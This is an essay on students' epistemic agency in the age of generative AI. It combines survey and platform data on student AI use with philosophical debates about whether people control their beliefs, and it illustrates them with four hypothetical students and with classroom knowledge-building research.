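# Epistemic agency: who generates, validates and owns knowledge when students use AI

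## The question and the terms it needs

Epistemic agency is, roughly, a person's active role in forming, checking and taking responsibility for what they believe or claim to know. The idea belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, and educational researchers use it to describe what a student does beyond taking in information. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code, has made it a practical concern. A student can now hand in a competent essay or a correct solution after doing most of the thinking or almost none, and the results may look alike.

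Teachers cannot see students' thinking, so they mark the work and infer the thinking from it. That inference could always be wrong, since a student could copy from a friend or pay someone to write the essay. But it was fairly reliable, because for most students the easiest way to produce a decent argument was to think of one. Now it is easier to ask an AI for one.

### How students use AI

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94% of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates surveyed in December 2025 had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. That figure covers very different uses. Some 61% had asked an AI assistant to explain a concept, 39% had used AI to structure their thoughts, and 25% had generated text and edited it before putting it into their work. The share who had put AI text directly into their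 work was 12%, up from 3% in 2024. The question asked what students had *ever* done, so the 12% is a share of students, and we can infer little from it about the share of essays that contain such text.

American college students report relying on AI much less than they think their peers do. Dartmouth (2026), a US college, surveyed a national sample of 1,003 college students in September 2026. Only 8% said that they copy and paste AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers do. For finding the answers to problem sets, the figures were 11% and 49%. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) call such gaps striking in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the working paper behind the survey. Students may be underreporting their own use or overestimating their peers' use, and the self-reports cannot show which. In the same sample, 70% said that AI had made take-home work unfair.

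Some evidence on problem solving does not depend on what students are willing to admit. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to read and move a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, college students' learning time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems.

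Students might be working faster simply because they are better students. One way to check is to look at a placement test that some students sit under supervision and others do not. Response times on word problems fell only in unsupervised tests. The answers are stronger evidence. Relative to graph problems over the same period, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85% without supervision and fell by 25% with it. So correct answers became more common in unsupervised tests while the knowledge they used to indicate apparently became rarer. The supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a fall of 2% to a fall of 44%. The records also don't show whether any individual student used a chatbot. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the student body that would push the two sets of results in opposite directions.

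*Agentivism* (2026), a paper that proposes a theory of learning for the age of AI, argues that learners can now produce polished work without a matching growth in their understanding or in what they can later do alone. This leaves open the question of what is missing when that happens. Answering it requires some vocabulary, most of it older than AI.

### The basic terms

A *belief* is the attitude a person has when they regard something as true. It need not involve reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of believing that a coffee mug is on the desk, which a person can do all morning without thinking about it.

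On the traditional analysis of *knowledge*, a person knows something when they believe it, it is true, and they are justified in believing it. Many philosophers think this leaves something out, because someone can have good reasons and still be right by luck. In a well-known example, a driver in a district full of fake barns happens to stop in front of the only real one and thinks, correctly, that it is a barn. Philosophers have not agreed on how to revise the analysis.

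*Justification* separates a well-founded belief from a lucky guess. On one common view, a person has it when they have sufficient reasons for the belief. On another, the belief must come from a reliable process, such as good eyesight in daylight, whether or not the person can defend it. On either view, a justified belief can still be false, since strong evidence can mislead.

In philosophy, *testimony* means coming to believe something because someone else says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that people learn most of what they know about history, science or politics this way. Yet philosophers find it hard to explain how a speaker's word alone can give a listener knowledge. This matters for any complaint that students take AI's answers on trust, because they take textbooks on trust too, and nobody expects a first-year student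 to re-run the experiments. Whether an AI system counts as "someone" whose word can be taken is a further question.

*Agency* is the exercise of a capacity to act, and philosophers usually have intentional action in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* discusses a person who intentionally turns on a light and so unintentionally alerts a burglar. On the standard view, the person does both. A student who submits an essay written entirely by AI acts intentionally, but it doesn't follow that they took any part in deciding what the essay claims. "Epistemic" agency refers to taking part in that decision.

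*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to an outside tool, as people do when they use a shopping list or a calculator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education*, reviewed 123 studies and found that the literature does not treat offloading as harmful in itself, since it can free attention for harder thinking. With generative AI, however, students can also hand over coming up with ideas, making decisions and judging the result. Wang and colleagues therefore ask which operations the learner still performs. There is more reason for concern when a student has AI decide which evidence is convincing than when a student has it format a bibliography, though both are offloading.

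### A working definition, and who disputes it

A person has epistemic agency over a claim to the extent that they take an active part in arriving at it, testing it and answering for it. Agency can vary from claim to claim, so the same student may have a great deal of it in chemistry and very little in an elective they dislike.

Some philosophers object even to the word "agency", because nobody can believe a thing simply by deciding to. Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, accepts that people believe things for reasons and change their minds, but denies that they are active in belief in any further sense. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, defends the notion but requires only an unobstructed capacity to respond to evidence. Writers on education tend to require more. *Vibe Compiler* (2026), a paper about a software tool for building research arguments, describes epistemic agency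 as a capacity to choose one's own questions, decide what counts as evidence and judge for oneself which claims are sound. The difference between these accounts matters most for a student who could weigh the evidence but does not bother to.

### Three questions about a claim

*Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) describes epistemic agency as involvement in creating, evaluating and justifying knowledge, and separates taking part in that work from being answerable for the result. It helps to split the question "Did the student do it themselves?" along similar lines into three: who *generates* a claim, who *validates* it and who *owns* it.

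To generate is to produce the question, the claim, the argument or the step in a solution, which is separate from putting it into words. If someone works out why a policy would fail and then gets help with the English, that person, not the helper, has generated the argument.

To validate a claim is to test it against evidence, reasons or independent sources before relying on it. A newspaper's fact-checker, for example, validates claims that other people generated. Even careful rereading to see whether a paragraph sounds right is not validation in this sense, because fluency is not evidence that the paragraph's claims are true.

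To own a claim is to stand behind it as one's own. Ownership is the least clear-cut of the three notions because it covers at least four things: deserving credit for the claim, being answerable for it (able, and properly expected, to give reasons and to defend or withdraw it), feeling that it is one's own, and being its named author. These often occur together, which is why ordinary speech uses one word for them, but they can occur separately. For example, a minister who reads out a speechwriter's text is answerable for what it says but may feel no attachment to it.

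Researchers already write about AI in universities as if generating knowledge were separate from being responsible for it. Poudyal examined 366 titles and abstracts from that literature and counted which actors they named and which kinds of words appeared nearby. AI was named most often, 2,050 times compared with 1,385 for students, and mostly in connection with action. Students appeared more often with verbs of knowing, judging and verifying. No sentence made AI explicitly responsible for anything, and the only sentence that linked AI with accountability denied that AI has any. The overall pattern is that AI produces and someone else, often unspecified, is responsible. Because these counts are of words that appear near each other in abstracts, they show how researchers phrase things, not what happens in classrooms.

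In a second paper, *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency* (2026), Poudyal accepts that people and AI systems can share the work of knowing, a relation he calls co-agency, but insists that people remain accountable for the resulting claims. This position makes sense only if one can say who is accountable for a claim without first determining who came up with it.

### Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan

Suppose a teacher asks a class whether their town should ban cars from its centre. Four students hand in equally good essays. All four argue for the ban on the grounds that the air would be cleaner and the shops would not lose trade. The teacher sees only the essays and gives them the same mark.

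Ana builds her own argument from what she remembers of a geography lesson and of living beside a busy road, and she works out how it bears on the question. She doesn't check any of her facts, including the one about the shops. Then she has AI polish the wording.

Ben takes the argument for his essay from AI. He checks that the sources it cites support what the essay takes from them. He could defend the argument if the teacher objected to it in class.

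Chloe also takes her argument from AI. She reads it, finds it convincing and, without checking anything, comes to believe that the town should ban cars.

Dan gives AI the question and submits the essay unread.

A teacher who cares only about who generated the argument will separate Ana from the other three. A teacher who cares only about who validated it will separate Ben, which puts Ana in the same group as Dan and may seem hard on her. Chloe and Dan are alike by both criteria, since neither produced the argument or tested it. But Chloe now has a view about cars in the town centre, while Dan got none from his essay because he does not know what it says.

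The four students group differently again when judged by ownership. All four put their names on their essays, so all four are formally authors. Ben can give reasons for what his essay claims. Ana can explain how she reached her conclusion but could not vouch for the claim about the shops if challenged. Chloe can sincerely say that her essay expresses what she thinks. Even Dan has some connection to his essay, because the school would call him in if one of its sources turned out not to exist.

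The cases are also less clear-cut than they look. Ana learned her remembered facts somewhere, probably from a teacher or a newspaper, so her argument rests on testimony she has forgotten receiving. Ben's sources may all be accurate while the reasoning that connects them is poor, in which case he has tested the evidence but taken the argument on trust. Chloe treats the AI system much as most people treat an encyclopedia, so her mistake, if she made one, cannot be simply that she believed what she was told.

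Usage surveys will not distinguish between these students, who all belong in Stephenson and Armstrong's 94%. If Ben and Chloe kept the AI's wording, they would tick the same box as Dan for putting AI text directly into assessed work, even though Ben has read the sources and Dan has not read the essay.

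## Whether people control what they believe

A teacher who found out how Chloe wrote her essay might tell her that she shouldn't have believed the argument without checking it. This assumes that Chloe had some control over what she believed. Many philosophers doubt that anyone has such control. If they are right, AI can't take away students' agency over their beliefs, because students never had any.

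### The sceptical argument

The doubt comes from a short argument:

1. People are responsible for their beliefs only if they exercise agency in believing.
2. They exercise agency in believing only if they control what they believe.
3. Nobody can believe a thing at will.
4. So nobody is responsible for their beliefs.

Responsibility is linked to agency. Nobody blames a person for being tall, because height is not something a person does. Agency is similarly linked to control. McHugh's *Attitudinal Control* gives the example of headaches. It would be senseless to tell someone that they ought not to have a headache, since they can't help it.

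The best-known defence of the claim that nobody can believe at will is a 1988 paper by the philosopher William Alston. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), Alston asked his readers whether they could immediately start believing that the United States is still a British colony if they were offered $500,000,000. It seemed clear to him that he could not, and he doubted that any human being could. The opposing thesis, *doxastic voluntarism* ("doxastic" means to do with belief), is that people have voluntary control over at least some of their beliefs. A single voluntary belief would be enough to make it true, but most philosophers now reject it if voluntary control means forming a belief just by deciding to.

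Agency may require some kind of control without requiring the ability to believe at will, in which case the argument's conclusion does not follow. Osborne, in *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, describes the problem as three plausible claims that cannot all be true: we sometimes rightly hold people responsible for their beliefs, responsibility requires voluntary control, and beliefs are not voluntary. Anyone who wants to answer the sceptic must reject one of the last two claims.

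The dispute is much older than Alston. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes treated believing as an act of the will, which let him hold people, not God, responsible for their errors. Thomas Hobbes objected that we accept a valid proof whether we want to or not. John Locke also denied that belief is directly up to us, and he concluded that rulers should not punish people over religion, because people could not change their beliefs on command. But Locke noticed that people can decide what to attend to, what evidence to gather and whether to reflect, so a person who cannot choose a belief may still have considerable influence over acquiring it.

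### Four kinds of control

Alston made this last observation more precise by distinguishing four ways in which a person can affect something.

| Kind of control | Example from action | Example from belief |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control: doing a thing just by deciding to | Picturing a pink elephant | Believing, on request, that the United States is a British colony |
| Non-basic immediate control: doing it right away by means of something else | Turning on a light | Opening a book so as to have a belief about the first word on page 3 |
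| Long-range control: working towards it on and off over time | Training for a marathon | Reading only one party's newspapers for a year in the hope of coming to share its politics |
| Indirect influence: affecting it without aiming at a particular result | Getting fitter after moving to a hilly town | Spending time with relatives of different politics and finding that one's own views shift |

Nearly everyone accepts that people can influence their beliefs indirectly, and most philosophers also accept that people can sometimes bring about a particular belief this way. Richard Feldman pointed out that if you want to believe the lights in your office are on, you can switch them on. This works only for facts you can change.

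Alston thought that influence was the only one of these that people reliably have over their beliefs, and that it was too weak to support duties to believe particular things. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, finds some weak steps in his argument. Alston held that since we can't make ourselves believe obvious falsehoods, we have no basic control over our belief in obvious truths either. But the handout points out that someone who couldn't believe the opposite of a claim, but could stop believing the claim, would still have some control.

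His argument about immediate control is better. Looking for more evidence can determine whether you form a view, but it doesn't let you choose which one. Ben can decide to look up the sources in his essay, but he doesn't control what they contain. Alston's objection to long-range control was that selective reading and carefully chosen company rarely produce the belief a person wants. This assumes that control has to succeed most of the time, which is debatable.

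Alston also warned against confusing belief with acting as if something were true. Lawyers and school debaters often act this way, and Dan chooses to do so when he submits his unread essay. The sceptical argument is about belief, so it applies to Chloe, who came to believe what her essay claims.

### Why believing is not an action

Alston's imaginary reward shows at most that people fail when they try. Bernard Williams had argued earlier that they must fail because of what belief is, not just because of human psychology. If I could believe things at will, he reasoned, I could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, and I would know this about myself. But to believe something is to take it to be true, so I could not regard a state of mind as my belief while knowing that I had adopted it regardless of its truth.

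Jonathan Bennett answered Williams by imagining a community, the Credamites, whose members sometimes will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence, then immediately forget doing so. They know they have this power, but they never recognize a particular belief as one they willed. The story does not seem contradictory, so Williams's argument does not rule it out.

In *Believing at Will*, Hieronymi (2009) accepts that Credamites are possible but denies that they believe at will. They *make* themselves believe, which ordinary people also do by slower means, such as finding evidence or changing the facts. Doing it faster doesn't turn it into believing at will. A god who could make soup just by deciding to would do it more easily than a cook, but no more voluntarily. On Hieronymi's view, the belief is the product of an action and can't itself be one, because the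 reasons for a belief and the reasons for an action bear on different questions. A person who believes that the butler did it owes reasons for thinking that he did. A large reward for believing it might be a good reason to want the belief, but it isn't a reason to think that the butler did it.

Setiya, the critic of epistemic agency, objected that by the same reasoning nobody could voluntarily intend to form a belief. Hieronymi accepts this consequence as correct. Her distinction matters in practice whoever is right about intentions. A teacher can offer marks for checking a source, because checking is an action, but it would be pointless to offer marks for sincerely believing the source.

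### Cases that look like choices

A minority of philosophers defend voluntarism, usually by citing cases where the evidence is unclear. Carl Ginet describes a traveller fifty miles from home who decides to believe that she locked the front door. Blake Roeber imagines someone walking towards a blurred road sign. From far away they should have no view on what it says, and from two feet away they should believe that it says "Exit 15". Somewhere in between, he argues, the evidence supports believing and withholding judgement equally well, and the person can do either.

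Even if these examples work, there may be few like them. We hold people responsible for many beliefs on which the evidence was not evenly balanced, including foolish ones they had good reason to reject. To answer the sceptic fully, voluntarists would have to show that people chose those beliefs too.

Brian Weatherson gives a more useful example. Mark sees a juice carton in the fridge and concludes that there is juice, but a housemate has put it back empty. Mark scolds himself, because this happens often in a student house and he should have thought of it. Weatherson counts the belief as voluntary because Mark could have stopped to consider the possibility. A critic can say that Mark controlled what he considered, and only indirectly what he believed. That seems right to me as a description, but Mark still has something to scold himself for.

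Other voluntarists compare belief with action more directly. Sharon Ryan imagines driving past a mother and child. She could not bring herself to run them over, even for a million dollars, yet she is still driving freely. Ryan argues that being unable to believe that the sky is green takes away no more freedom than this. The comparison is not quite fair, because the driver fails to do it because she doesn't want to. Someone who accepts a bet on believing that the sky is green may badly want to succeed and, as McHugh points out, will still fail.

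In experiments by Turri, Rose and Buckwalter, most non-philosophers agreed that characters in short stories could choose what to believe. Nottelmann, Booth and Lomholt then showed that people call a belief "chosen" even when the believer clearly acquired it indirectly, so the first result is weak evidence about believing at will. Cusimano and Goodwin found that people attribute more power to change beliefs to others than to themselves. If people are wrong about others rather than themselves, and teachers make the same mistake, teachers will overestimate how easily a student could have believed something else.

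Some recent defences of control over belief locate the choice in something other than assent to a single claim. *How We Choose Our Beliefs* (Salmieri and Bayer, 2013) argues that Alston was wrong to equate choosing a belief with assenting to one specific claim. Odoj argues that although people can deceive themselves, they can also monitor and correct their own thinking, which leaves them some freedom.

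### Control without choice

McHugh agrees that beliefs are not voluntary but denies that responsibility requires them to be. His main evidence is that people are responsible for their intentions, which are not voluntary either. Suppose someone offers you a reward for *intending* to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you go on to drink it. If you have no reason to drink it, you will not manage to intend to. But if you intend to betray a friend, others can rightly blame you even if you never get the chance. McHugh concludes that there must be a kind of control other than control at will.

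People exercise what McHugh calls attitudinal control whenever they revise a belief or an intention directly in response to reasons. Someone who sees good evidence that it has rained comes to believe it without first deciding to. On accounts of this kind, agency consists in *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to form and change beliefs in response to evidence and reasons.

Following the moral philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, McHugh divides the capacity into *receptivity*, which is recognising reasons, and *reactivity*, which is changing one's mind accordingly. A person with a paranoid delusion lacks receptivity, since they explain away any evidence they are offered. A person who sincerely rejects a prejudice but still can't stop believing it lacks reactivity. Neither person is responsible for the belief in the ordinary way. Other people are responsible for a belief if the process that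 produced it is their own and would have produced a different belief in a suitable range of other circumstances. The belief itself need not rest on a good reason, so McHugh allows that people can be responsible for wishful thinking if they would have resisted it in some other situations.

Hieronymi (2008) argues in *Responsibility for believing* that we are responsible for our beliefs because they embody our take on the world, and that this same feature guarantees they could not be voluntary. On this view, the involuntariness that the sceptic treats as an excuse is a feature of the things for which people are most fundamentally responsible.

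*Epistemic control without voluntarism* (Kearl, 2023) illustrates what such control adds. Tia draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and becomes confident that the last one is black. Ham draws the same 99 balls, but his confidence comes from a hammer blow to the head. They hold the same belief, but Ham's merely happened to him, while Tia's depends on what she takes to be evidence for what. She would have expected something else if the balls had been of many colours.

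Even so, responding to reasons may not be enough to make people responsible for their beliefs. *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* argues that a belief can respond to reasons in the way McHugh describes without the believer being responsible for it. Rik Peels considers hypothetical people whose beliefs respond properly to whatever evidence reaches them, but who can't look for more evidence or develop better habits of thought. He thinks we would not hold them responsible for what they believe. *Against Epistemic Agency*, a thesis that rejects four ways of locating such agency, denies that responding to reasons explains it either.

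Peels's objection matters for students because a complaint about an unchecked belief is usually that someone didn't look for more evidence, rather than that they responded badly to the evidence they had. McHugh could reply that ignoring the need for more evidence is itself a bad response to a reason. That would cover a student who suspected that a source was invented and carried on anyway, but it is less clear that it covers one who never suspected it.

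Osborne argues that responsibility for a belief does not require control over it. On his account, being responsible for a belief means that it makes sense for others to ask you for your reasons. This avoids the dispute about kinds of control but leaves open what a person could have done differently.

### Simion's reversal

Simion thinks the sceptic reasons in the wrong direction. Both sides can agree that if people are responsible for their beliefs, believing is an exercise of agency. The sceptic infers from the lack of agency that there is no responsibility, whereas Simion thinks the evidence for responsibility is overwhelming and infers that there is agency. People constantly criticise one another's beliefs, and those criticised usually defend themselves with reasons instead of protesting that they couldn't help it.

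She also argues that the sceptic mistakenly treats belief like height because it is a state and not an action. Sitting in a chair and holding a glass of wine are states too, but they involve a person's agency in a way that height doesn't. Sitting can involve agency even if the person fell into the chair by accident, because what matters is how the state continues. Belief is also not the only thing that can be epistemically good or bad. Asserting, inquiring and judging can be too, and these are as much up to people as other actions.

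A sceptic can reply that criticising someone does not always imply that they are responsible. McHugh gives the example of a person whom a brain injury has left unable to care about others' suffering. We may judge this person harshly even though they can't help it, and perhaps we criticise beliefs in the same spirit. People do answer such criticism with reasons, but they may only be trying to show that the belief is correct. Simion has identified a widespread practice that sceptics need to explain, but she has not shown that they can't explain it without appealing to agency.

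Jennifer Lackey, who writes about false confessions, disagrees with other defenders of epistemic agency about when someone exercises it. She holds that people exercise it in what they say when their words respond to evidence. Interrogators can bypass a suspect's agency by depriving him of sleep until he confesses. They can exploit it by lying about the evidence, so that he reasons well from false premises. They can also subvert it by threatening him with execution, which leaves confession as the only real option.

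Simion objects that Lackey's test also excuses people who simply ignore the evidence. A liar's statements don't respond to evidence either, but a liar is not in the same position as an exhausted suspect. Similarly, in ethics, someone who drives past a drowning child to get to a party fails to respond to a moral reason, and that failure is an exercise of moral agency, though a terrible one.

### Exercise Minimalism

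Simion's alternative, which she calls Exercise Minimalism, has two conditions. A person's action (in a broad sense that includes believing) is an exercise of their epistemic agency just in case:

- epistemic norms govern it, and
- the person has an unobstructed capacity to respond to the reasons that those norms generate.

The person does not have to respond well, or even respond at all. What matters is that nothing stood in the way.

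Simion explains obstruction by separating capacity from ability. A virtuoso at the bottom of a swimming pool still has the capacity to play the piano but temporarily lacks the ability. Circumstances can take away an ability, as the water does here, and so can a person's own condition, as when someone has slipped a hallucinogen into their drink. People are not responsible for what they fail to do because of an obstruction that came from outside, but they can be if they caused it themselves. A man who locks himself in his car when he sees a child drowning can't save the child, but he is still to blame because locking the door was itself a bad exercise of his agency.

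Simion applies this to George, a sexist. When a female colleague who is an expert and a male colleague who is a notorious liar on the subject contradict each other, George believes the man. On Simion's account, George has the capacity to respond to testimony, but his bias blocks it when women speak. His belief is therefore not itself an exercise of agency, but he is still responsible for it because acquiring the bias was his own doing.

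This verdict is less of an advance on Lackey than it seems. Simion presents George as a problem for Lackey because Lackey's test implies that George's belief does not express his agency, but Exercise Minimalism implies the same. It adds an account of how George acquired his bias, which Lackey could also give. Simion's grounds for blaming George also depend on that account being true. If he absorbed his contempt for women from his father at the age of six, it is hard to see how he brought the obstruction on himself, and those grounds are weaker.

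McHugh's version of reasons-responsiveness handles ordinary cases of bias and lying better than Lackey's, because it considers what the person would do in other circumstances. Simion replies with a more extreme case, a person so disposed to lie that no reason would ever stop him. This person fails the test of reactivity, so McHugh's account would not hold him responsible, even though he is a worse liar than someone whom a reason could stop. McHugh might accept this, since he excuses people whose compulsions are irresistible. The disagreement is about whether a sufficiently entrenched vice is still a vice or has become an incapacity, and neither of them says when that change happens.

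### Agency as improving one's methods

In *A Case for Epistemic Agency*, Olson (2015) agrees with the sceptic that nobody chooses individual beliefs. He argues that people exercise agency through their ability to refine the methods by which they form beliefs. His example is Campbell, who can just about tell scotch from rye. Campbell reads tasting notes, learns the vocabulary and pays attention as he drinks, until he can judge a whisky's age and region. He makes himself a better judge of whisky without ever deciding what to believe about a particular glass.

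Such changes can also be quick. Sophie, a philosophy student, overhears an older student say "ad hoc" when he means "ad hominem", and she starts making the same mistake. After a friend corrects her, she resolves to be more careful about weak evidence, and from then on she judges less hastily.

Olson uses this to answer the sceptical argument. He accepts that others can hold people responsible for whether they fulfil their duties, but he denies that this requires voluntary control over each belief. He argues that control over one's methods is enough.

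Hilary Kornblith, who has called epistemic agency "nothing more than a bit of mythology", thinks this sort of control is beside the point. He compares the believer to a security guard with a metal-detecting wand, who decides where to point it but doesn't control whether it beeps. Likewise, people can direct their attention and reflect, but a mechanism they don't control produces the belief. Olson replies that there are good and bad guards, and that a guard who has learned to use the wand well deserves some credit for what it finds. He also compares belief to resting heart rate, which, unlike hair growth, people can influence indirectly. They can't lower it just by deciding to, but they can take up jogging.

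Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij objects that people cannot improve where they most need to. People find it hard to notice their own biases, and when they try to correct for them, they often correct too little or too much. Olson thinks this sets the standard too high. An archer who misses three feet to the left and then two feet to the right has overcorrected, but her second shot is closer to the target.

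Both replies are reasonable, but in making them Olson concedes that the agency involved is ordinary agency, the kind people use in taking up jogging, directed at an epistemic goal. Kornblith could accept this and keep his main claim, that people play no active part when the belief itself forms. Olson admits that the dispute is partly about words.

### Sosa and Kornblith

Ernest Sosa, Kornblith's main opponent, ties agency to competence in judgement. As Kearl describes his view, a person has *animal knowledge* when they are right because of a skill or virtue. *Reflective knowledge* also requires being in a position to know that one's connection to the truth is safe. A student who recalls a formula correctly because she has a good memory has animal knowledge. If she also knows that her memory is reliable for formulas of this kind, she is closer to reflective knowledge. For Sosa, a person shows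 full agency when the two levels of knowledge fit together.

In *Epistemic Agency*, Kornblith argues that each version of Sosa's account of agency has problems and that Sosa does not need the notion anyway. Sosa wants agency to explain why we can evaluate beliefs as good or bad, but Kornblith thinks other parts of Sosa's theory already explain this. Competence is an obvious candidate, because we can call someone's eyesight good and the beliefs they get from it well founded without supposing that they did anything.

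Kearl takes a middle position, treating reflective knowledge as an ideal of agency rather than a condition for it. If it were a condition, gifted young mathematicians who see an answer at once, without conscious reasoning, would count as less active than a slower thinker who takes hours to reach it.

Kornblith's objection looks right when a teacher marks a belief as false or badly supported, since the teacher need not assume that the student had any control over it. But teachers also tell students to do something differently next time, and that advice is useless unless the student can follow it. Olson's modest notion is enough to make sense of such advice, whether or not it deserves a special name.

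### Chloe's unchecked belief

Suppose the sources for Chloe's essay were easy to find and she had an evening to spare. Epistemic norms govern what she believes, and nothing prevented her from responding to them. Under Exercise Minimalism, her belief is therefore an exercise of agency, though a bad one if she ought to have checked. Simion adds that people can't opt out of these norms. A pianist who watches television isn't playing badly, but a person who believes something carelessly is still believing, so the norms still apply.

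The verdict changes if Chloe could not have checked the claim, perhaps because the study about shops was behind a paywall or she lacked the statistics to follow it. But she could still have declined to make up her mind, so her belief would not automatically be excusable.

For McHugh, the answer depends on what Chloe would have done with a worse argument. If she would have rejected a claim that shops double their trade whenever a town bans cars, she was responding to reasons, though she didn't demand much of them. If she would have accepted anything in fluent English, it is doubtful whether she was receptive to reasons at all. A teacher could find out which by giving her a bad argument and watching what she did with it, but not by reading the finished essay.

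Olson would look at Chloe's habits. One unchecked essay reveals little about them, and she might react to a mistake as Sophie did, by becoming more careful. If she keeps using AI the same way no matter what it gets wrong, she is neglecting the part of believing that she most clearly controls.

None of these accounts implies that Chloe lacked agency merely because the argument came from AI. Under Exercise Minimalism, even Dan exercised agency. If handing in an essay amounts to asserting what it claims, then Dan made assertions without caring whether they were true, which Simion counts as a bad exercise of epistemic agency. This is a sensible result for someone who wants to hold Dan responsible. On a minimal account, then, all four students exercised agency, but they differ in how well they exercised it and how much of the work they did themselves.

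### When AI makes a belief hard to revise

So far AI has been a source that a student can take or leave. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, considers whether it can also make beliefs harder to change. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists and came to believe that white people are superior. She later learns that science offers no support for this, and she wants to give the belief up. Coeckelbergh describes three ways in which AI might hinder her, especially on social media:

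- **Direct manipulation.** Someone uses AI to profile Claire and target her with racist propaganda.
- **Epistemic bubbles.** Personalised search and recommendations leave out the voices that would challenge her.
- **Defaulting of statistical knowledge.** AI readily supplies a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, while evidence about causes takes more effort to find.

Coeckelbergh insists that Claire keeps her basic capacity to change her mind, but says that keeping the belief takes no work while revising it takes a lot. He compares this to a nudge, which steers people without removing any option, as when a supermarket puts organic food where shoppers will see it first. He also draws on Gunn and Lynch, who argue that the internet makes it harder to exercise epistemic agency responsibly. Yet in a single sentence he writes both that Claire "cannot actualize her potential"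 for agency and that exercising it "becomes more difficult". These claims differ, because the first implies that something obstructs her agency and the second only that something tempts her not to use it.

When propaganda gives Claire misleading reasons, it abuses a capacity that is still at work, as the interrogator does by lying about the evidence. If the deception is so thorough that she can no longer tell true reports from false ones, she is more like the driver among the fake barns. Simion thinks the driver still has his capacity for knowledge but has lost the ability to know.

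Bubbles are harder to classify. Claire can't respond to evidence she never sees, so a bubble she doesn't know about obstructs her. If she knows she is in one and stays because it is comfortable, it only tempts her, and Simion would blame her for choosing to inquire in a place she knew was polluted. An echo chamber, whose members learn to distrust all outsiders, works more like George's bias, because contrary evidence may reach them and have no effect.

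The statistical default is the clearest case of temptation, because Claire could look for the causes of the correlation she sees. Coeckelbergh suggests that easy answers encourage "epistemic laziness", a readiness to stop at whatever the technology supplies. This is plausible, but his thought experiment does not show how often it happens or how strong the effect is. He is also writing mainly about search engines and social media, where Claire is struggling to get rid of an old belief, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for an argument is usually acquiring a new belief.

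Chloe's situation is closest to this last kind. The AI system gave her an argument that looked complete, and believing it was less work than checking it. As long as she could reach the sources, this tempted her but did not obstruct her. Temptation can still affect how much we blame her, because it comes in degrees. Ten minutes of checking is not much to ask of a student, but ten hours might be. Under Exercise Minimalism, these degrees don't affect whether she exercised her agency, since her capacity was either obstructed or it wasn't. A teacher can only take them into account afterwards, when judging how badly she exercised it.

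## How educational researchers define epistemic agency

To assess Chloe's agency, philosophers would ask what she did, or could have done, in coming to believe her essay's argument. Educational researchers took up the term because of a different problem, which is that in most classrooms the teacher decides what the class investigates, which ideas it takes seriously and when an answer is good enough. A student can respond sensibly to every reason the teacher gives her, and so meet McHugh's or Simion's criteria for epistemic agency, without making any of those decisions.

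### Taking over the teacher's work

Much of the classroom research builds on the work of Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter, who developed an approach called *knowledge building*. Students work together to improve ideas that the class can use, much as researchers do within a field. Scardamalia (2000) wrote in *Can Schools Enter a Knowledge Society?* that this requires students to "acquire agency over their own minds".

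On her account, epistemic agency starts when students notice how an idea of their own, perhaps a vague one, relates to one from elsewhere, such as a textbook theory or a classmate's remark. They work through the relation until they reach some resolution, ideally a revised idea, which they then start to work on. Teachers usually do this comparing and reconciling for them.

Scardamalia thinks that teachers find it fairly easy to hand over tasks and projects but keep the "executive processes": setting goals, finding problems that would stretch the class's understanding, noticing when work falls short and deciding what to do about it. Teachers also tend to be the ones who connect today's lesson with yesterday's, or one student's work with another's. She would gradually hand all of this to students, which she says even universities tend not to do.

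Scardamalia's list does not include writing things up. A student who chooses a question, sees that her first answer is weak and decides what to look into next has taken over much of the teacher's work, even if AI tidies her report. But Scardamalia also holds that responsibility for these processes begins with being able to set out and refine one's own theory, so a student who gets the theory from AI has skipped the step on which the others depend.

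Students who propose their own theories will often be wrong, and a common worry is that their mistakes will spread. Scardamalia replies that in fifteen years she and her colleagues had seen no sign of knowledge-building classes holding on to misinformation or preferring weak ideas to better ones. Their long experience in these classrooms makes this testimony useful, but they also designed the approach.

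Scardamalia and Bereiter (2006), in *Knowledge Building*, go further and treat the advance of knowledge as the improvement of ideas "rather than as progress toward true or warranted belief". They describe a class of fifth and sixth graders studying gravity. Most began by thinking of gravity as a substance inside objects, and most still thought so at the end. Yet they seemed less comfortable with the idea. One student wrote that if people have mass too, she could not see why scraps of paper don't fly across the room towards us. (The student's sex is my guess, and the point does not depend on it.)

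The class had learned little of the accepted physics, but it had progressed from where it began by finding a serious problem with its own theory. In McHugh's terms, the student who asked about the paper had become receptive to a reason against a belief without yet giving up the belief.

Scardamalia and Bereiter say that teachers can adopt this standard without settling philosophical questions about truth. Someone who believes in fixed truths can regard improvement as the only way to approach them. That is reasonable advice for running a class, but improvement needs a direction. An idea can become more elaborate and more popular with a class while getting worse. The question about the paper looks like an improvement largely because it points towards the account of gravity that physicists accept.

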